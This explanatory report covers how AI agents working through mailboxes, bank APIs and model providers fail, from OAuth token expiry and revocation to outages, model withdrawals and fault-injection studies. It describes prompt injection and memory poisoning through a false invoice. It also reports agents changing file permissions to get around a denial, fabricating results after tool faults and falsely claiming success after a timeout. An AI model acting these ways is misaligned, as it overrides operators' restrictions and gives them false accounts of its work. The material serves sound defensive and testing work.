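# Failure Modes and Threats to AI Agents That Act Through External Accounts and Resources

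## What does an AI agent depend on when it acts through accounts?

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, and it pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. Many agents work inside the kinds of accounts people use, such as mailboxes, bank accounts, code repositories and cloud subscriptions. Such an agent can act only as long as several outside parties let it, and it acts with whatever authority they have granted. It can therefore fail because an account closes, a permission lapses, the money runs out, or someone else gets hold of its authority and uses it.

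A small company might use an agent for part of its bookkeeping. The agent reads supplier invoices in the company mailbox, pays them through the bank's API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and keeps notes on suppliers in a memory file. The bank limits the agent's payments to $2,000 a day, and the company budgets $300 a month for the language model. The company is called the operator, meaning that it runs the agent and is responsible for the accounts. The mailbox, the bank's API and the model provider are called services, which are external systems that the agent acts on or depends on.

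### The loop of reading, deciding and calling a tool

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define an agentic system as one that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools, observes the results and updates its plan. It continues this cycle until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. By their definition, people also check on the system much less often than it acts.

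The model only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, handles the rest of the cycle. It stores state, passes on tool calls and enforces limits. When the bookkeeping agent starts a session, the harness assembles the context, the text that the model will receive: the task, the memory file and a list of tools with descriptions. The model then outputs a request in a fixed format, for instance to list unread messages. The harness attaches the credential, sends the request to the mail service and adds the reply, which includes an invoice for $640, to the context. The model next outputs a request for the supplier's bank details from the memory file, and then a request for a payment. The harness checks the payment against any rules the company has programmed, forwards it to the bank and adds the bank's confirmation to the context. Finally, the model outputs a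 request to record the payment in the memory file, and the cycle starts again with the next message.

The model can therefore request a payment without seeing the bank key, provided that the harness attaches the key. A limit enforced by the harness or the bank applies whatever text the model produces, but the model may not follow a limit that is only written in the task description, such as "never pay more than $2,000 a day".

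### Five dependencies

The agent needs credentials, tools, persistent state, a budget and the model, and control over each of these lies partly outside the company.

A credential is anything that proves a right to use a service. The bank and the mail provider issue the agent's credentials, and the company stores them. The issuer or the company's administrator can revoke a credential at any time. The employee who granted access to the mailbox can also withdraw it.

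A tool is code that turns the model's request into a call to a service. The company may have written the mailbox tool itself and taken the bank tool from an outside developer. That developer can change or abandon the tool, and the bank can change its API or take it offline for maintenance, so a tool that worked yesterday may return errors.

Persistent state is everything that survives from one session to the next and can shape later actions, including the memory file, task lists, permissions, stored credentials and logs. The company or its hosting provider can delete the memory file but has much less control over what it contains, because the agent writes it largely from e-mails that suppliers send. An outsider can therefore influence the file's contents without having access to the company's storage.

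The budget includes the $300 the company allots for the model, the daily limit the bank enforces and any quota a service imposes on requests. Anyone who sends a message to the mailbox uses up a little of the $300, because the model has to process the message to find out whether it matters.

The model usually runs on its provider's computers. The provider can suspend a customer's account, retire the model version on which the customer tested its agent, or suffer an outage. A company that runs an openly available model itself depends instead on hardware and on staff who can maintain it. Bryan, Severi and colleagues point out in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025) that the damage can outlast the interruption. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an organisation hands its financial recordkeeping to an agentic system, the system's provider goes out of business, and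 nobody in the organisation knows how to produce the accounts by hand.

### API keys, OAuth and MCP

Services recognise an agent in one of two common ways. The simpler is the API key, a long random string that the bank issues once and the harness sends with every request. The bank ties permissions and limits to the key, in this case $2,000 a day. Many keys have no expiry date. To replace one, the company deletes it in the bank's settings and creates another. Every program that used the old key stops working until somebody installs the new one.

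OAuth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in its present main version in 2012, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. For the company mailbox it works as follows:

1. The company registers its harness with the mail provider, so that the provider can identify the program that asks for access.
2. The harness sends an employee's browser to the provider's consent page, together with the scope it requests. A scope is the set of actions that a credential permits, such as reading mail but not sending or deleting it.
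3. The employee signs in with the provider and approves the request. The harness never handles the password.
4. The provider returns a one-time code, which the harness exchanges for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
5. The harness attaches the access token to each request. The mail service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the action.
6. The access token soon expires, often after about an hour. The harness then presents the refresh token and receives a new access token, with no employee involved.
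7. The employee, an administrator or the provider can revoke the access, which means ending it before its expiry date. The refresh token then stops working. An access token already in circulation may survive a little longer, because some services check only its signature and date and do not ask the issuer again.

The arrangement keeps the most exposed credential short-lived, but it requires a renewal step that has to succeed many times a day. In their usual form, keys and tokens work for whoever holds them, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from a thief with a copy. Scopes are also coarse. A bank can grant permission to make payments, but no ordinary scope can limit them to suppliers who have really delivered something, so a valid credential does not establish that the agent should make a given payment.

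Agents increasingly connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard released by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. A developer writes an MCP server for a service, such as the bank. The server gives the harness a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format, and the harness puts this list into the model's context. When the model requests a tool, the harness passes the request to the server, which calls the bank and returns the result. A company can thus connect an agent to a new service without writing its own code for it, but text by an outside developer then enters the context, and the server often holds the credential. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard and reports that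 99 MCP-related vulnerabilities entered the public CVE catalogue of software flaws in 2025.

### Accident or attack, and what the operator loses

The same failure can be accidental or caused by an attacker. Two groups of researchers, for example, classify resource exhaustion in opposite ways. Bryan and colleagues define it as the work of a "threat actor" (an attacker). In their scenario, a crafted prompt makes a system call its reviewing agent 100,000 times, which uses up the model's quota. Syed and colleagues list it as a safety failure and give the example of a loop that causes 10,000 unintended API calls. Both examples are hypothetical. To an operator, they would look alike at first, with an exhausted budget and a long log. The remedies differ because fixing the loop solves the problem, but a blocked attacker will look for another method.

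The other distinction is between kinds of loss. Security engineers divide losses into those of confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) and availability (being able to use a thing when one needs it). Microsoft defines security failures in agents by the same three losses. These categories apply equally well to accidents, so combining them with the distinction between accident and attack gives six cases for the bookkeeping agent.

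| Loss | By accident | By attack |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The agent answers a supplier's question and attaches a payment list that shows what the company pays everyone else. | A thief copies the bank key from a developer's laptop and downloads the company's statements. |
| Correctness | The model reads an invoice for $180.00 as $1,800 and pays it. The sum is below the daily limit, so the bank accepts it. | A false invoice contains a sentence telling the agent to record new bank details for a real supplier. The next payment to that supplier goes to the attacker. |
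| Availability | The employee who consented to the mailbox access leaves, an administrator closes her account, and the agent can no longer read invoices. | Somebody sends thousands of long false invoices, and processing them uses up the month's $300. |

The false invoice combines prompt injection (text the agent reads and treats as an instruction) with memory poisoning, in which false content in the agent's memory influences later sessions. In a similar example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The flood of invoices need not be large, since 6,000 messages exhaust the budget if each costs five cents to process.

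Real incidents tend to progress from one kind of loss in the table to another. The thief with the bank key begins by reading statements, which is a loss of secrecy. If the key also permits payments, he can then make false ones. The company revokes the key, and the agent cannot pay anybody until a new one is in place, so the defence itself reduces availability. An operator who has never practised revoking and replacing a key may hesitate when speed matters most.

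### Two published classifications

Security teams have two main lists to work from, and the way their authors compiled them explains much of what they contain. The taxonomy by Bryan and colleagues comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems in order to find their weaknesses. According to Microsoft, the team first catalogued failures from tests of the company's own agents, then had other Microsoft departments vet the catalogue, and refined it through interviews with outside practitioners. The result has 27 failure modes, sorted into security and safety and, on a second axis, into modes unique to agents and older ones that agents make worse. In June 2026 Microsoft added seven more on the strength of a year of red-team work against deployed agents:

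- compromise of the agentic supply chain (plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates)
- hijacking of the agent's goal
- escalation of trust between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a session's context
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of the agent's capabilities or architecture

Microsoft's summary of that year reports how often attacks of various kinds succeeded only in words such as "high frequency", without counts.

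The other list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, whose rankings of common software weaknesses many security teams use as a baseline. OWASP (2025) describes more than a year of work, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies and an evaluation by an expert review board. Banks, regulators and cloud providers also took part in a public consultation, according to Sotiropoulos, who co-led the project. The ten entries run from goal hijacking and tool misuse to cascading failures and "rogue agents". In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario present the entries as a response to real incidents and name an incident for six of them. The list has a narrower purpose than Microsoft's, which also covers matters such as users' emotional attachment to an agent.

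Agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lists were not developed independently. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, and his colleague Dan Jones sat on OWASP's review board. Bryan and colleagues also name an earlier OWASP guide to agentic threats among their influences.

Neither list covers much ordinary operational failure. Of Microsoft's 16 original security modes, 14 involve someone acting in bad faith, either in the definition or in the sample scenario. Some scenarios do involve the agent's own mistakes. In one, a user says "get rid of it" about a single record and the agent deletes the whole table. In another, an agent deletes all existing entries from a nearly full database to make room for new ones. But no mode covers a credential that expires or a service that goes down. Bryan and colleagues list "agent denial of service" as a possible effect,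 and their description would fit an expired token, but the six modes they attach it to all require an attacker. The closest case is the bankrupt provider, though they classify that failure as the organisation's loss of knowledge. None of the seven additions, as Microsoft describes them, concerns expiry or outages either.

OWASP's entry on cascading failures more clearly includes accidents, since in Sotiropoulos's one-line definition a cascade can begin with "a single fault or malicious event". His example is a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and sets off a chain of shutdowns. The entry on identity and privilege covers credentials that give too much access, but none of the ten definitions mentions credentials that stop working. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications includes runaway spending under "unbounded consumption", but the agentic list has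 no separate entry for it.

These omissions follow from the method. Red teams look for what an adversary can do, so they wouldn't count an expired token as a finding. Bryan and colleagues also leave out failures that agents merely inherit from the underlying models, and Microsoft calls the updated version "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Both lists work well for threat modeling. But a company that relied on them alone would test its bookkeeping agent against poisoned notes and hostile invoices, and might never disable the mailbox token for an afternoon to see what the agent does.

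## How does an agent lose access to an account?

The bookkeeping agent can lose access to its mailbox without an attack or a bug in its code. Its token may have expired, an administrator may have tightened a policy, or the mail provider may be having an outage. The harness normally detects the loss from the three-digit status code that a web service sends with each reply. Codes that begin with 4 indicate a problem with the request, and those that begin with 5 indicate a problem at the service. The harness can repair some losses in a second, but others last until somebody outside the company makes a decision.

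| Cause | What the harness usually receives | Who can restore access |
|---|---|---|
| Access token has expired | 401 (credential not accepted) | The harness, using the refresh token |
| Refresh token has expired, or somebody has revoked it | 400 with the error "invalid_grant" when it asks for a new access token | A person, by consenting again |
| Narrower scope or new policy | 403 (action not permitted), or results with items missing | The employee or an administrator |
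| Too many requests | 429, often with a waiting time | Nobody needs to act; the limit resets |
| Suspended account | 401, 403 or a login page | The service, usually after an appeal |
| Outage | A code from 500 upwards, or no reply at all | The service |
| Model withdrawn or retired | Often 404 (not found) | The provider; the operator can switch models |

Services do not always use these codes in the standard way. GitHub returns 404 when a token lacks permission for a private repository, so that strangers cannot find out whether the repository exists. An agent that works through a browser may get no error code, because the site redirects it to a login page that loads with a success code. A harness that checks only the code will then record a successful visit. Some mail services announce new messages through a subscription that the harness has to renew. A lapsed subscription is even harder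 to notice, because the bookkeeping agent receives no invoices, just as it would in a week when none were sent.

### Expiry and failed refresh

Suppose a task takes eight hours and each access token lasts one hour. The first token covers the first hour, so the harness has to refresh seven times. If each refresh succeeds 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.995⁷, or about 96.6%. About 3.4% of runs would be interrupted. A company that runs the task on 250 days a year would average eight or nine interrupted runs a year.

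The 99.5% is an illustration, and the assumption that failures are independent matters more than the exact rate. If the failures are brief network faults, a single retry lowers the chance of losing a refresh to 0.005² and the share of interrupted runs to about 0.02%. If the provider no longer accepts the refresh token, every retry fails, and the agent stays locked out until a person consents again.

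Refresh tokens can stop working for reasons unrelated to misuse, and Google tells developers in its OAuth documentation to write code that anticipates this. If an application for external users is still in "Testing" status, its refresh tokens expire after seven days, unless it requests only the user's name, e-mail address and profile. A pilot of the bookkeeping agent could therefore run well for a week and then stop. Google also limits each Google account to 100 refresh tokens per registered application, and issuing another invalidates the oldest without warning.

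Formstack's *Google Account Token Limitations*, a help page from a maker of online forms, describes how customers reach Google's limit of 100 tokens. Each form's connection to Google Sheets, Drive, Calendar or Contacts uses one token, so five forms with all four connections use 20. The 101st connection breaks the first, and the customer may notice only that some Drive folders do not load. A developer who reauthorises an agent's harness for every test run could disable the live agent in the same way. The limit does not apply to service accounts, which belong to an application instead of a person.

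Disuse can also end access. According to *Google OAuth invalid grant*, by the integration vendor Nango, Google invalidates a refresh token after six consecutive months without use. An agent that a company runs only for its annual accounts would therefore have an invalid token every year. Watson (2026), in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), notes that a user may also grant access for a limited period. Refreshing the token does not extend that period.

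Unified.to, another integration vendor, warns that an application often cannot tell from Google's error response why the token stopped working, and recommends asking the user to reconnect the account. An agent that runs overnight then has to wait until somebody reads the request.

### Two workers and one refresh token

A refresh token is attractive to thieves because it carries all the access the user has granted the application. RFC 9700, the IETF guidance on OAuth security, therefore requires a safeguard for public clients, programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as an application installed on a laptop. The provider's authorization server, which issues the tokens, must either bind the refresh token cryptographically to one copy of the program or rotate it. With rotation, every refresh returns a new refresh token and invalidates the previous one. If a thief and the real program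 both use a stolen token, one of them will eventually present an invalid one. The server cannot determine which one did, so it revokes the current refresh token. This stops the thief but also forces the real program to obtain the user's consent again.

An agent can trigger this protection without any thief. Suppose that two workers of the bookkeeping agent process invoices in parallel and share a refresh token, R1:

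1. At 10:00 their access token expires, and both workers receive a 401.
2. Worker A sends R1 and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. The server invalidates R1.
3. A fraction of a second later worker B, which does not yet have R2, also sends R1.
4. The server detects the repeated use and revokes R2. Worker B receives "invalid_grant".
5. Worker A may be able to continue until 11:00 on its new access token. It then sends R2, and the server rejects that too.

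Worker A therefore fails an hour after the cause. An operator who reads only the 11:00 log will see a single, correctly made refresh request that the server refused.

In some descriptions of this race, the server revokes the whole grant, meaning everything the user's consent produced. RFC 9700 mentions revoking only the active refresh token, though it also describes how a server can identify every refresh token that belongs to one grant. In either case, the agent needs a person's approval again.

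A single worker can cause the same failure if the server's reply to a refresh gets lost. The server has already replaced R1, but the worker still holds it and tries again. Retries help an agent recover from brief network faults, but the server can't distinguish this one from a thief using a stolen token. Some authorization servers avoid this by accepting the previous token for a short grace period, which also gives a thief more time to use it. To prevent the race between workers, an operator can let one process handle all refreshes and hand out the access tokens. That process should save each new refresh token before doing anything else, since a crash before the save would leave it with the old one.

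An agent's exposure depends on the provider and on where the harness runs. A harness on the company's own server can usually store a secret and authenticate with it at each refresh. RFC 9700 does not require refresh token rotation for such programs, although a provider may still use it. Google's documentation describes an application that stores one refresh token and reuses it whenever an access token expires. An agent on a service of that kind is more likely to reach the limit of 100 refresh tokens.

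### Revocation and narrower permissions

People often cut off an agent's access without realizing it. When an employee removes the application from her Google account, all its tokens become invalid immediately, as Nango explains. Resetting her password also invalidates a refresh token that covers Gmail. RFC 9700 allows servers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change or a logout. The employee who connected the company mailbox might change her password after receiving a suspicious e-mail and never learn that she had stopped the supplier payments.

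Security specialists also complain that permissions last too long. An article contributed to The Hacker News by the security company Material Security argues that OAuth grants survive both password changes and employees' departures. It cites the company's own research, in which 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor such grants at scale. Material Security sells a tool for monitoring them, and its claim about passwords is too broad, given Google's rule for Gmail. Still, a forgotten grant does give a thief lasting access, which is a good reason for services to revoke refresh tokens readily, even though this will stop some legitimate agents.

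Administrators can also require people to sign in again at short intervals, which can be set from one to 24 hours on Google Cloud. When the session ends, an application that uses the person's access to the cloud platform gets the same "invalid_grant" error as it would for a revoked token, although an additional field in the reply can identify the policy as the cause. With a one-hour limit, an eight-hour task could fail after the first hour even if the application refreshes its token reliably. Google tells developers not to run server jobs on a user's credentials because nobody is there to sign in again.

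A narrowed scope removes only some of the agent's abilities, so the loss can go unnoticed for longer. Google lets users approve only some of the permissions an application requests, and Workspace administrators can restrict particular scopes later. Google advises developers to compare the scopes they received with the ones they need and to disable any features that won't work. Without this check, the bookkeeping agent might read invoices for weeks and get its first 403 error on the day it has to reply to a supplier.

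### Suspended accounts

An agent can lose access because the service suspends the account, in which case a new token does not help. Services suspend accounts that they suspect of fraud, spam or automated use that their terms forbid, and a legitimate agent can look suspicious. The bookkeeping agent, for example, might sign in from a data centre at three in the morning and open 400 messages within minutes, much as an intruder copying a stolen mailbox would.

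The service cannot see the company's instructions to its agent. If it waits for an explanation and the account has been stolen, the customer loses data or money in the meantime. If it doesn't wait, an automatic system may close the company's account, cite the terms of service only in general terms, and leave the company to an appeal of unknown length. Both the service's caution and the company's objection are reasonable. They are hardest to reconcile when the agent signs in with an employee's password and operates the website like a person, because the service then has no record that anyone authorised a program. With an OAuth grant, the service knows which registered application is making the requests and can block that application while leaving the mailbox open.

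A suspended mailbox can also make other accounts harder to recover. If the bank sends its confirmation codes and password resets there, the company may be unable to replace the bank key until the mail provider decides the appeal.

### Outages across several services

The bookkeeping agent needs at least six systems working at once: the mail service, the bank's API, the model provider, the server that issues OAuth tokens, the machine that runs the MCP server, and the storage that holds the memory file. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all six are available 0.999⁶ of the time, or about 99.4%. Each system is then down for just under nine hours a year, and the agent lacks at least one of them for about 52 hours a year.

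Real services are rarely fully independent. If several of the six run on the same cloud platform, their outages overlap and the total falls towards nine hours in the extreme case. But a backup system on that platform would fail along with them.

An operator also cannot work out from the percentage how many tasks will fail. If the 52 hours consist of one-hour outages, an outage will begin during roughly one eight-hour run in 20. If each outage lasts ten hours, one will begin during about one run in 200. To estimate interruptions, an operator therefore needs to know how often a service fails and for how long, and a promise of "99.9%" includes neither.

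### Withdrawal of the model

Model providers regularly retire old versions of their models, normally on dates they announce in advance. Requests for the old version then fail, or the provider passes them to a newer one. The operator can enter a new model name in a minute but has to test the agent again, because the new model may handle the same invoice differently.

A commercial dispute can also end access. Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the firm behind it in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, with at most 76 days' notice, which OpenAI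 gave in full. OpenAI cited its experience with Elon Musk's companies, writing that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, so most users had alternatives. European rules on switching cloud providers were less help to Cursor, because they protect customers who choose to leave a provider and don't cover those whose provider drops them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

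Developers could have kept some access by entering their own OpenAI API key in Cursor. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), the key would have worked for chat and supported agent requests, but not for background agents, automations or the command-line version. The workaround would therefore have excluded much of the work that runs unattended.

The cut-off did not happen. OpenAI extended the access on 12 November without setting a new cut-off date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would also get OpenAI's most advanced models, and that the agreement contained stronger protections on how customers may use them. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI did not explain the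 reversal. Operators who spent the autumn moving their agents to another model could not have known in August that the move would prove unnecessary.

Customers of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had a few hours, rather than 76 days, before losing access. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order, issued on national security grounds, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, inside and outside the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

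On the evening of the suspension, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. One call succeeded shortly before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and the next, a minute later, failed with a 404. The response included a message that Fable 5 was not available and a recommendation to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. A harness that treats every 404 as a wrong address would have reported a configuration error, because the information that the model was unavailable was in an English sentence written for people.

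Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter lacked specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Officials had not published their evidence, so the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic's description.

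The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). For nearly three weeks, neither the operators nor Anthropic could restore the service on their own authority. Choosing another American provider would not have removed the risk entirely, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

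According to RANE (2026), Anthropic announced that after Fable 5 came back, it would fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. An agent set up and tested for Fable 5 could therefore receive some answers from a different model while every request appeared to succeed.

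## What do agents do when a tool or credential fails?

The harness can handle some errors without involving the model, by refreshing an expired token or repeating a request. It passes the rest to the model as text, and the model has to choose the next step. Most errors call for one of four responses.

| Response | When it fits | For the bookkeeping agent | Harm if the agent misjudges the error |
|---|---|---|---|
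| Wait and retry | Rate limit, short outage, dropped connection | The bank's API returns 503, and the agent tries again a minute later | It spends its budget on a request that can never succeed |
| Obtain a new token | Expired access token | The mail service returns 401, and the harness uses the refresh token | It keeps asking for access that somebody has withdrawn |
| Use an authorised alternative | The usual route has failed, and the operator has approved another | The mailbox is down, and the agent downloads the invoice from a supplier's portal where the company gave it an account | It takes a route that nobody approved |
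| Stop and report | Missing permission, or no approved route left | The bank returns 403, and the agent tells the accountant which invoice is unpaid | A task that needed one more minute stays unfinished |

If the agent made a mistake in its request, such as leaving out a date, it should correct the request and send it again. Other errors have no standard answer. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classes a missing file as ambiguous because the agent may need to look elsewhere, run a different command or tell the user. The paper also warns that a timeout does not prove that an action failed. For example, a bank may have made a payment to a supplier before the connection broke, and a retry would then pay the supplier twice.

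### Why a 403 is hard to interpret

A 403 (action not permitted) can result from a fault, such as an administrator removing the wrong scope while tidying up, or from a decision, such as a freeze on payments to a supplier during a dispute. The agent receives the same code in both cases and often can't tell which applies from the accompanying text. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of MCP servers in which structured error fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a remedy.

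Stopping and reporting is the better default, even though it will sometimes delay work unnecessarily. If the agent mistakes an administrator's slip for a deliberate decision, an invoice goes unpaid until somebody reads the agent's report. Mistaking a payment freeze for a fault and finding another way to pay is worse, because the agent overrides the company, which may not get the money back.

Researchers differ on how to score an agent that works around a denied permission. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), an agent that receives a 403 error passes only if it reports the refusal and attempts no workaround. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) counts a workaround as recovery. In its experiment, the operating system denied access to a file but let the agent change the file's permissions. Allowing agents to make that change raised DeepSeek-V4's share of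 correct answers from 9.7% to 81.9%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, from zero to 4.2%. Counting this as recovery is reasonable in a test environment where nobody had a reason to protect the file. But the more capable model was far better at carrying out these steps, which on a company's server could undo a restriction that somebody had set on purpose.

### How much work is lost

To see how agents respond to failures, researchers use fault injection, deliberately making a tool fail at a chosen point. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) first looked for the failures that developers complain about. They had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from open-source MCP projects. Of the 14,829 threads that described a failure, about 70% concerned an explicit error message, and most of the rest concerned wrong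 results or calls that never returned.

The team then built software that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and reproduces this mixture of faults. They ran 25 tasks three times each with two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions (no added software, software that changed nothing, and software that injected faults), for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model rated task completion, and the mean score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 under faults.

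gpt-oss-120B has about six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20B, a model from the same family, but it kept no greater share of its normal score when tools failed. It also finished fewer runs (91.1% versus 95.6%), although that difference could be due to chance. Both models finished more than nine in ten runs, usually with a worse answer, so an operator who counted only crashes would have missed most of the damage.

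The score drop overstates how badly the agents behaved. About 91% of the injected faults were permanent, because people mostly file reports about problems that persist. If a task needs a permanently broken tool, even an agent that stops and explains the problem will probably score poorly on completion.

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures an agent couldn't avoid from those caused by its own poor decisions. Their method fixes in advance whether a retry can succeed, the agent must switch to another tool, or the task can no longer be completed. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. The conditions were deliberately severe, with a 40% chance of a fault on each ordinary tool call until the task reached its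 fault limit. The largest drop was in a model with 4 billion parameters. The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion, lost between 6 and 33.5 points, so size may have helped somewhat in this experiment, but it didn't remove the problem.

Chen and colleagues excluded impossible tasks from their success rates because the benchmarks they built on give no credit for stopping correctly. Their figures therefore don't show how often agents stop when they should, which is what a company most needs to know about how agents respond to 403 errors.

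### Loud and silent failures

Agents handle loud failures much better than silent ones. In a loud failure, the tool returns an error code or doesn't reply. In a silent failure, it returns a normal-looking reply with old, incomplete or wrong data.

AgentCheck, an open-source testing tool by Mazumder and Lia, records an agent's normal run and then replays it with one tool response changed. It has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault, including some attacks. Mazumder and Lia tested five configurations built on four models. The best, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 scenarios, and the worst, with Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. On average, the five passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, server errors, 403 errors and changed data fields, but just under half of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data.

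In one of the stale-data scenarios, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labeled with the year. Three of the five configurations presented that figure as current. DeepSeek accounted for the year by adding a United Nations estimate of about 1.43 billion for 2024.

Mazumder and Lia also tested automatic retries with Llama, which raised its passes from three in ten to ten in ten on both timeouts and 403s. Retries didn't help with stale data, where passes went from four to three, because a retry rule reacts to errors and an old census figure doesn't produce one. The 403 result is not a reason to retry real refusals, which would usually stand. AgentCheck changes only a single response, so the repeated request presumably went through. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating those findings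 as a hypothesis.

Kaynar and colleagues measured what agents tell the user after a fault. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each of which had another route to the answer. Across 2,100 runs with four models, 45.6% of answers were correct. Another 17.3% were fabrications, in which the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported result as fact. In the remaining 37.1% the agent reported a failure or gave no result. The type of fault made a large difference, as these five of the nine types show:

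| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Reported failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required (401) | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. A bookkeeping agent that received half of a list of unpaid invoices could add them correctly and still understate the company's debts.

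Kaynar and colleagues found that agents invented answers less often after many failed attempts than after few. Among persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. When the data was partial or malformed, agents nearly always accepted it the first time, which the researchers call silent ingestion. To test whether this explained the difference, they made the same call fail at the same point and varied only the reply. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after partial data and in 16.0% after an explicit refusal.

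The tested remedies worked best on obvious failures. Instructing the agent to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, because the agent could not report a gap it had not noticed. Using a second model to supervise the agent and code to compare its answer with the tools' output reduced overall fabrication to 10.8%. The rate with partial data was still 32.1%, because the wrong total followed from the rows the agent had received.

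### False reports of success

An agent can also claim to have taken an action that it never took. In one AgentCheck scenario, Llama called a tool to check the timing rule for a scheduled job, and the call timed out. Llama then told the user that the rule was valid and that it had created the job. The bookkeeping agent would make a similar mistake if it sent a payment request, got no answer from the bank, and recorded in its memory file that it had paid the invoice.

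*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on an isolated installation of GitLab, a system for hosting code. The agents had to read certain files, create an issue (a ticket that describes a problem), write a report and verify the result. In one condition, the verification tool returned a pass without having run. In an early experiment with this condition, GPT-4o mini produced the correct files and issue in all 24 runs, but only one run met the full requirements, which included a genuine verification. With automatic retries, three runs met them, but the retries didn't cause the improvement, because a forged pass doesn't trigger a retry. When the harness used its own record of which tools had run to detect the missing verification, and gave the agent another turn, 23 runs succeeded.

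Agents sometimes give unsupported answers for reasons other than tool failure. In 450 runs with injected faults, Iannillo and colleagues found 27 in which the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools. They found 21 such runs when the tools worked normally. In many of the 27 runs with faults, the agent had called no tool, so the fault could not have misled it.

### Advice and the placement of error messages

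Developers often add advice to error messages to help agents recover. Gupta's main study, with 1,944 planned runs, tested whether this works. Its six conditions were a normal run, a one-second rate limit, a five-second rate limit, a burst of 503 errors, a forged verification, and a permission that GitLab withdrew after the agent had made a change. If an agent tried to finish too early, the harness sent either a list of unfinished steps with advice or a neutral invitation to take one more turn.

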